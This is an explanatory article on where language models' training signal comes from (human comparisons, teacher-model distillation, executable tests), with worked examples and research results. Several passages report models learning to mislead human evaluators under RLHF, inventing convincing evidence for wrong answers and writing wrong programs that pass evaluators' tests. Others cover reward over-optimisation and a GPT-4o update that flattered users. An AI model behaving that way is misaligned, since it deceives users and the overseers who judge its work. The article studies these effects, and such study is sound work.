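# Human judgement, teacher models and executable checks as sources of training signal

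## What is a correctness signal, and where does it come from?

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It produces a response by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the sequence. Training changes the model's internal numbers so that some responses become more probable and others less. This requires a correctness signal, which is any information in training that marks one output as better or more correct than another.

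Correctness signals come from people, other models or executable checks. Human judgement covers what people supply directly, such as demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and corrections. A teacher model's outputs, token probabilities or verdicts help train another model, the student. An executable check returns a verdict on an output without a person or model judging it. The usual examples are unit tests, answer matching and proof checkers. Published training recipes commonly mix these sources, in proportions that change from one stage to the next.

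### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in text from the web, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories select from a pool 10 to 20 times as large. The correctness signal comes from people, but it is weak because the target at every position is just the token the author wrote next. A false sentence that remains after filtering therefore counts as much as a true one.

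Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further for conversation, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

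Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected set of data, much of it mathematics, code and text written by other models. Post-training follows, and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text has now been chosen as an example of what the model should do.

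Preference tuning works on whole responses. A person or a model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training moves the student towards the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons are first used to train a reward model, which can then score any response in place of the judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the student directly on the pairs.

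In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses, each response is scored, and the update makes high-scoring ones more probable. Each complete response or sequence of actions is called a rollout. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, but training recipes now mostly use "reinforcement learning" to mean a later stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which many of the scores come from executable checks. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgement against a program. RLVR is the newest of the three, and Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called it the "de facto new major stage" of 2025.

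In many recent recipes, developers train several copies of a model, each intensively in one domain, and finish by using these specialists as teachers for a single student. *ACLArena* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers use a teacher's scores on the student's own rollouts to consolidate gains from earlier training.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents all six stages in order for a model of 16 billion parameters. Pretraining used 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-training about 100 billion. The model was then extended to longer texts, followed by SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on instruction following, and distillation from several teachers. The early stages also take most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3 Think, a fully open model of 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days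 for everything up to the finished base model and about 9 for post-training.

The order is common but not fixed. The Olmo 3 recipe ends with RLVR rather than distillation, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) runs distillation on the student's own rollouts before reinforcement learning. The stages also overlap. Ettinger's team included instruction data and written-out reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages.

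### One function, three verdicts

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle number after sorting. For a list of even length, it is the average of the two middle numbers. A student model writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    if len(numbers) == 0:
        return None
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
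    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function returns the correct median for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle numbers, which is usually wrong. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, it returns 6 instead of 5.5.

A human judge might compare this version with one that averages the two middle numbers, and choose the second. The signal consists only of that choice, so it doesn't show which line is wrong. It also depends on the judge noticing the error for lists of even length, which they may miss because the faulty version is shorter and looks tidy.

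A teacher model assigns a probability to each token in the student's version, given the tokens before it. A good teacher would probably test for even length straight after sorting, so it gives a low probability to the word `return` at the start of the last line. The rest of that line may score well, because the middle position is the natural continuation after `return`. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows this pattern in a real case. A small student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, and the teacher penalises the tokens that open the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, since it follows predictably from the text before it.

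The usual measure of the gap between student and teacher is KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. It is calculated on text that one of the two models wrote. Each token contributes the logarithm of the writer's probability for it divided by the other model's, and these values are averaged. If the student wrote the text and gave `return` a probability of 0.8, while the teacher gave it 0.1, the token contributes the logarithm of 8, about 2.1. A token to which both give the same probability contributes nothing. The measure is not symmetrical, so the result depends on which model wrote the text. The reverse form, common in distillation, averages over the student's own samples.

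KL divergence is also used in RLHF, where the training objective subtracts a multiple of the divergence between the current model and its starting point. This penalty keeps the model from drifting far as it is trained to score higher. Distillation uses the divergence in a similar way, and Thinking Machines described it as a one-line change to reinforcement-learning code that already has this penalty, with the teacher replacing the starting model.

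An executable check runs the function. Invent with Python, a collection of programming exercises, has a hand-written test suite for this task. The tests require `None` for an empty list, 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 5.5 for the numbers from 1 to 10 in scrambled order, and 6 for a certain list of nine numbers. A loop then reshuffles the nine numbers a thousand times and checks that the result is 6 each time. The student's function passes every test except the one with ten numbers, and a single failure is enough for a verdict of fail. Like the person's choice, that verdict covers the whole function and doesn't identify the faulty line, but it requires almost no resources to obtain and is the same on every run.

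### Source and channel

A training signal has a source and a channel. The source is who or what decides which output is right. The channel is how that decision reaches the model, either through examples that it imitates or through a reward on its own rollouts. SFT and reinforcement learning are different channels, and neither is tied to one source, such as humans for SFT or automatic checks for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between how a training method uses feedback and where the standard behind that feedback comes from.

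The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation use the same machinery to generate rollouts but take their signals from different sources. Reinforcement learning takes its signal from reward evaluation. In on-policy distillation, a student trains on its own rollouts while a teacher scores each token, so the signal comes from the teacher's probabilities, with no external reward.

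Each source can use either channel. The examples below come from recipes Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: OpenAI's InstructGPT, the open Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

| Source | Imitation of examples | Reward on the model's own rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | InstructGPT: SFT on about 10,000 mostly human-written examples | InstructGPT: a reward model, built from comparisons, scores the rollouts |
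| Teacher model | Tülu 3: SFT on about 1 million examples, mostly from models such as GPT-4o | MiMo-V2-Flash: specialist teachers score the student's tokens |
| Executable check | DeepSeek-R1: SFT on the model's own samples after filtering | Tülu 3: RLVR on about 10,000 prompts |

The bottom left cell is the least obvious. It uses rejection sampling, which means sampling many responses, discarding the poor ones and fine-tuning on the rest. For the median, a developer could sample a hundred functions, run the tests on all of them and keep those that pass. The tests are then used to select the training data rather than to give a reward. DeepSeek-R1 is an imperfect example because about a quarter of the roughly 800,000 samples in its training set were general queries, where there is little that a check can verify.

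DPO fits neither column well because it learns from a fixed set of responses, as imitation does, but also pushes the model away from the losing response, which plain imitation never does.

The way a signal reaches the student also matters. A student that imitates examples learns from situations it may rarely reach when it writes for itself. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice seldom reaches. Reward on rollouts trains the student on situations it does reach, but an ordinary reward gives only one result per rollout, like a win or loss at the end of a game. A teacher that scores every token is more like a coach who grades each move.

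### Sources are rarely pure

A person wrote the median tests, and if that person had left out the list of ten numbers, the faulty function would have passed them all. The tests can run during training without a human, but their verdict still depends on a human decision about what to test. Yang and colleagues make the same point about executable rewards in general, noting that people may have written the tests, set the goals or chosen which outcome to observe.

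Some automatic checks score an output without running it. SWE-RL, a method for training models to repair software, scores a proposed patch by its similarity to a stored correct patch. Grading the student's function this way would mean comparing its text with a reference answer. A correct function that took a different approach would lose marks for not resembling that answer.

A teacher model may itself have learned from other signals. The specialist teachers behind MiMo-V2-Flash first went through extensive reinforcement learning in their own domains. If a teacher learned to write median functions by failing tests, its probabilities pass some of the tests' influence to a student that never runs them. Similarly, much of what is called human feedback now comes from models, as Lambert observes. But a model that judges answers may be applying a person's criteria, written out as a rubric. For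 Baichuan-M2, a medical model, another model generates the rubrics. Yang's group still counts the reward as grounded in human judgement, because the criteria for a good answer come from patient records, real conversations and the standards written into the rubrics.

To keep track of this, Yang and colleagues propose a five-level ladder of receding human supervision:

- L0: people provide an answer, preference or judgement for each training instance.
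- L1: reward models, rubrics or model judges apply human criteria again and again.
- L2: rewards come mainly from elsewhere, such as the model's own confidence, agreement among its samples, available references or outcomes in an environment.
- L3: the tasks and environments also change during learning, with models generating or selecting them, while people set broad goals and limits.
- L4: feedback, tasks and model develop together in a lasting loop, and people keep to intent, safety constraints and independent oversight.

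A signal's source does not determine its rung on the ladder. A test suite written for one function belongs at L0, on the same rung as a person choosing between two versions, because the next function will need its own suite. A proof checker sits at L2 because it can check any number of new proofs with one fixed set of rules. RLHF occupies two rungs, since the comparisons are L0 and the reward model trained on them is L1. A teacher's token probabilities have no obvious rung, and where they belong seems to depend on what the teacher was trained on.

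The ladder records who does the recurring work during training, so a higher rung doesn't necessarily mean a better signal. Yang's group explicitly declines to treat it as a scale of capability or reliability. For example, agreement among samples is an L2 reward, but it can reward wrong answers. Suppose a developer has no tests, samples sixteen median functions, runs them all on the numbers from 1 to 10 and takes the most common output as correct. If most of the sixteen share the student's mistake, the most common output is 6, and training penalises the functions that correctly return 5.5.

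Each source can therefore miss an error in a different way. A person can overlook the even case, a teacher can make the same mistake as the student, and a test suite can lack the test that would catch it. One question is how far each source can take a model before it reaches the signal's ceiling, the point where more training on that signal stops improving true correctness. Another is why the signal mix, the proportions in which a stage draws on the three sources, changes between pretraining and the end of post-training. Cost and availability partly explain the change, but the order of the stages also matters. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in controlled experiments that a stage's effect depended on the state in which the previous stage had left the model, and that a stage could improve the current model while making the next stage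 less effective.

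## How far can human judgement take a model?

People usually supply demonstrations for SFT first, then comparisons for RLHF. The trained model's output can be better than anything those people wrote, but only if they can tell good work from bad and the reward model's scores reflect the difference.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

A model trained to imitate people also reproduces their mistakes. If a fifth of the people who write median functions forget to handle lists of even length, a fifth of the median functions written by a model that imitates them perfectly will have the same bug. More demonstrations would make the imitation more accurate without improving the functions.

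Comparisons make a model less limited by its demonstrators' skill, because people can often recognise work that they couldn't produce. Someone who has never programmed can still check that a program gives 5.5 as the median of the numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve centred on the demonstrators' average. A judge who always picks the best of ten samples gets a response about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the best of a hundred is about 2.5 above it. Training towards the chosen responses raises the model's average without anyone having written a better example.

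Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found this effect in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, which used Reddit posts and the summaries users had written for them. When a model had only learned to imitate such summaries, evaluators preferred its output to the users' own summaries 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of the size trained on human comparisons of summaries, the figure was 61%.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every response a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

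P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. The predicted chance that the person will prefer the higher-scored response is 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scored A higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scored B higher by 1.

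The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A high score means that people would probably prefer the response to others, not that it is correct. For example, when people compare two functions that both compute the median incorrectly, one of them still wins.

The last step trains the language model to maximise

average score − λ × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

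where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The comparisons alone determine which answers training favours, and the penalty controls how strongly it favours them. Suppose the starting model writes the faulty median function 80% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time, and the correct one's fitted score is higher by 1. Training raises the correct function's share to 40% with λ at 1, and to 93% with λ at 0.25. But if the judges had missed the error and preferred the shorter, tidier version by the same margin, training with λ at 0.25 would cut the correct function's share to less than 0.5%.

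### Disagreement and noise

People who compare the same two responses often prefer different ones. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Individual labellers chose the more popular response more often than that. If two people each pick the more popular response with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. This corresponds to a gap of about 1.65 between the responses' Bradley-Terry scores.

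Random disagreement is fairly harmless given enough data, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to randomise its choices, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from those it would otherwise have given. They then trained smaller reward models on the noisy labels. The benefit of optimising against these models still grew with the number of comparisons, following the same kind of curve with a slightly looser fit.

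Combining several people's verdicts doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people whether computer programs were correct. Different people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If their mistakes had been independent, verdicts that correlated 0.49 with the truth would have correlated only about 0.24 with each other. So people were largely making the same mistakes, and hiring more of them wouldn't have helped much.

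Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. If half of all users want long answers and half want short ones, the comparisons split evenly and the fitted gap between long and short answers is 0, the same as if nobody cared about length.

### Over-optimising the fitted score

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and optimisation then finds the responses it scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this optimisation can go before it does harm. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the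 smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 samples gives a d of about 2.4.

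One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. Out of 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the pick was a pothole, which the gold model liked better than the sponge. Averages over many questions follow smooth curves, with constants α and β that depend on the reward model and the method:

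| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero, and this peak is the highest gold score that optimising against that particular reward model can reach. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Beyond the peak, the small model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times.

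The KL penalty doesn't raise this ceiling. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, training settled at different points on the same curve, much as if they had stopped it early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A larger reward model or more comparisons did raise the curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

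Removing the reward model, as DPO does, doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true score.

How much would more comparisons help? Aouad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gain in true score:

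gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that training allows, σ is the spread in the true quality of responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so allowing more divergence than the comparisons can support brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, the data limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%, and doubling it would take about a trillion comparisons.

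The experiments covered the same range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and clearly ruled out gains that grow in proportion to M or its square root. They distinguished less reliably between growth with log M and growth with the square root of log M, but both flatten quickly. The experiments only selected and reweighted existing samples, so they didn't test the law by training a language model, and they haven't yet tested it with human judges.

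The bound assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, but they can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve would predict if α and β stayed the same and the distances covered in each round added up. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, gives k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which is the single-round score plus βd log k.

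Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried a similar approach on short stories and plans for research experiments, with a stronger model acting as the human expert. When they used a reward model no stronger than the model in training, the expert's scores started to fall within a few hundred steps. For stories, training with this reward model achieved at most 8% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Repeatedly fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's latest written feedback achieved about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores were much less robust.

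### Errors the judge cannot see

In the gold-model experiments, the judge is right by definition. Human judges make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit these in addition to the reward model's mistakes. The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF trains models to do this.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, 35 experienced readers were given a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 problems and had the evaluators judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which.

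The training reward for the questions came from reward models fitted to human judgements. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to do the same, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
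|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests. Wrong programs could now pass all of a student's three to five tests, whereas those from the earlier model had typically failed the first one.

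The experimental conditions were harsh. The readers were already struggling before RLHF began, with error rates above 40% on a choice between two answers, and both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. In the programming task, the reward came from an executable check that simulated a hurried person. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. This suggests that the original reward caused the models to mislead people, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

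OpenAI had a related problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

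Trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The users rated single replies, and a reply can be pleasant to read but bad for the person who acts on it, even if it contains no factual errors.

### Models that exceed their judges

So far, the judge's mistakes have passed to the model, or even grown. This doesn't always happen. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the role of the human judge. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the results, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels for comparison. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

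PGR = (student on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones. The PGR is then 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0.

Almost all the students did better than their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task:

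- On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor, they recovered about 25%. Adding a reward for confidence in their own answers, even where the labels disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%.
- On chess puzzles, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors.
- On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

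The last result is the most relevant to RLHF, and it is the weakest.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already represents many tasks from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. The supervisor's mistakes interfere when they follow a pattern that is easy to learn, and the model copies more of them if it trains for too long. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point required the correct labels.

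The set-up may also be too favourable. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's mistakes. And pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, which wouldn't be true of a task that no person can do.

Later work has mostly narrowed down the conditions under which a student can surpass its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches its chance of being right), and confirms the danger of overtraining on weak labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are close in size, and a supervisor far weaker than the student is still a poor one. Other researchers are trying to use weak labels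 more carefully. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers whether the student can already answer the question, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adjusts the weights given to several supervisors during training.

### Training without new labels

If labels only have to indicate something the model has already learned, the model might be able to produce them itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another.

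The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it takes an example, uses the model to find the most likely label given all the others, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled "true". It keeps the new label if this raises the total score, which rewards predictability and subtracts a point for each contradiction. It sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, especially early on. The rule against contradictions matters because labelling everything "true" would be perfectly predictable.

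After fine-tuning on its own labels, a Llama model recognised correct maths solutions 77.0% of the time, against 78.1% with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the method scored 68.0%, while labels from individual people gave 65.5%. The right answer there was the majority vote of four people, so the model had become better at predicting human judgement, not independent of it. The method most clearly outperformed people at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, scoring about 80% against human annotators' 60%.

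The researchers also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 comparisons that it had labelled itself, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. These scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they don't show which assistant people would have preferred.

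The method fails when the model has no reason to think of the concept the developer wants. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing.

Unsupervised elicitation can also produce coherent labels for the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that adding a sycophancy cue to maths problems lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Cues based on punctuation or grammatical tense lowered it less. The researchers suspect this is because sycophancy is more prominent to the model. Most of the methods labelled examples by the most prominent feature, regardless of which one the prompt asked for.

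### What only people can supply

A more capable model wouldn't have solved the poem task. Unlike the median of the numbers from 1 to 10, which is 5.5 whoever asks, whether a poem should mention the sun depends on who wants the poem. Someone has to express that preference, either by choosing between poems or by writing a rubric.

Even with unsupervised elicitation, Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended. In the Claude experiment, people also chose which conversations to compare and defined the better response as the more "helpful, harmless, and honest" one. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could use ratings to measure how much users liked the update, but it still had to decide how much weight to give their approval against its other aims for the assistant.

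## How far can a teacher model take a student?

A teacher model can give a student a target for every token, which would take human labellers far too long. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have all the teacher's abilities and make all the same mistakes. Most students perform much worse than their teachers, though a few perform better.

### Training on the teacher's text

In off-policy distillation, the student learns to predict text that the teacher wrote. The fullest version uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position, the student's loss is

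−Σ q(z) log p(z)

where q(z) is the teacher's probability for token z, p(z) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. As Lambert shows in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, this equals the entropy of the teacher's predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) plus the KL divergence between teacher and student. Nothing the student learns changes the teacher's entropy, so training can only lower the loss by lowering the divergence. This is the forward form of KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's samples.

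Developers often run SFT on the teacher's text instead, which also trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher would continue a function with `if` 80% of the time and `return` 20% of the time, about 80% of its samples have `if` at that point. A student that predicts the samples as well as possible also arrives at 80% and 20%. SFT needs only the text, so it works even if the teacher's owner hides its token probabilities or the two models divide text into tokens differently.

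In both versions, the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, a weakness called exposure bias. For example, the teacher's median functions might always test for even length right after sorting. If the student skips the test and writes `return`, it could still recover by handling both even and odd lengths in the returned expression, but no training example demonstrates this.

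Long responses make the problem worse. If each token carries a 0.1% chance that the student will depart from the kind of text it was trained on, it has a 37% chance of staying within it for 1,000 tokens and a less than 1% chance for 5,000. Lambert compares this to a result about agents that learn by imitation. If an agent makes errors at a rate ε while following its teacher's path, its total errors over L steps can grow in proportion to εL², because a longer path has both more chances for a first error and more steps that can go wrong after it. An agent that has learned to recover can reduce this to εL. He cautions that the mathematics doesn't carry over exactly to language models, which predict probabilities rather than choosing a single right or wrong action.

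### Grading the student's text

In the version of on-policy distillation that Thinking Machines describe, each round works as follows:

1. The student writes a rollout, and the training program records the probability the student gave to each token it picked.
2. The teacher processes the rollout in a single pass, without writing anything, and assigns its own probability to each of those tokens.
3. The program calculates an advantage for every token, which is log(teacher probability / student probability).
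4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, with larger advantages having more effect.

The updated student then writes new rollouts, so the training data keeps up with its current mistakes.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3, and the update lowers the token's probability sharply. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is log 1.6, or +0.47, and the update raises the probability slightly. This token's advantage can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, even if the teacher gives it a probability of 1, but it has no lower limit.

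The average advantage over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising one lowers the other. Forward and reverse KL divergence can favour different students. Suppose a teacher computes medians by sorting the list half the time and calling a library function the other half. About one time in a million, it mixes up the two methods and writes a function that crashes. One student always sorts. Another uses each method 45% of the time and writes the crashing mixture the other 10%.

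| | Always sorts | Uses both methods, crashes 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.11 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | 1.06 |

Forward KL is high when the student leaves out something the teacher writes, and reverse KL is high when the student writes something the teacher wouldn't. Reverse KL is often more useful for a small student that can't master everything, because it is better for the student to do one thing well than two things badly. However, Jin, Min and colleagues report in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes a student's output less diverse and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain.

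The four steps also take a shortcut by judging each token only by its own gap. Each token affects everything that follows, so an exact calculation would credit or blame it for the gaps at later tokens too. Thinking Machines found no benefit from the exact calculation and used the shortcut. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) favours the shortcut because exact updates are much noisier. Its upper bound on the variance of an update grows with the fourth power of the response's length for the exact calculation, but only with the square for the shortcut. Making responses ten times longer therefore raises the bound 10,000-fold for the exact calculation and 100-fold for the shortcut.

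### When the grades mislead

Fu and colleagues found that a student can earn good grades for useless text, although Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value means that the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. One of their students fell into a loop, repeating the same words. Once a passage has started repeating, more repetition is the most likely continuation, so the teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probabilities, and its token-level grades did little to discourage the loop. More generally, the teacher's grades become less reliable as a rollout moves away from what the teacher would have written, and the gaps between the two models' probabilities vary more later in the response.

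Fu's team identified two other problems. Most of the student's sampled tokens had negative advantages, so a few positive ones dominated the update. Those can include filler words and short continuations that contribute little to the answer. The models may also split the same text into different tokens. For example, the student might write the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens where the teacher would use two. The teacher then gives the first piece a low probability, and the update penalises the student for text identical to the teacher's.

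A negative advantage also doesn't specify what the student should write instead, as Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. Suppose the student gives `return` a probability of 0.8, `middle` 0.15 and `if` 0.05, while the teacher strongly favours `if`. When the student samples `return`, the update lowers its probability and raises the alternatives in proportion to the student's own probabilities. `middle` therefore gains the most, and `if` isn't directly reinforced until the student happens to sample it.

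Fu and colleagues' solution is to compare the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens at each position, rather than only on the token the student picked. Across five mathematics benchmarks, their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 28.2 before training, and its teacher averaged 56.0. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score to 36.4, and ignoring the troublesome special tokens raised it to 40.7. Comparing several tokens at each position brought it to 41.7, which closed about half of the original gap between student and teacher.

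The teacher and student in this experiment started as the same model. The teacher had reached 56.0 through SFT on text from a larger model, with far more examples than the student received, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. But unlike SFT, on-policy distillation is limited to grading what the student writes. Thinking Machines note that SFT can teach tokens the student would never have produced, while reverse KL selects among behaviours the student already has. They therefore started with SFT on teacher text, as many recipes do.

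### The teacher's errors become part of the target

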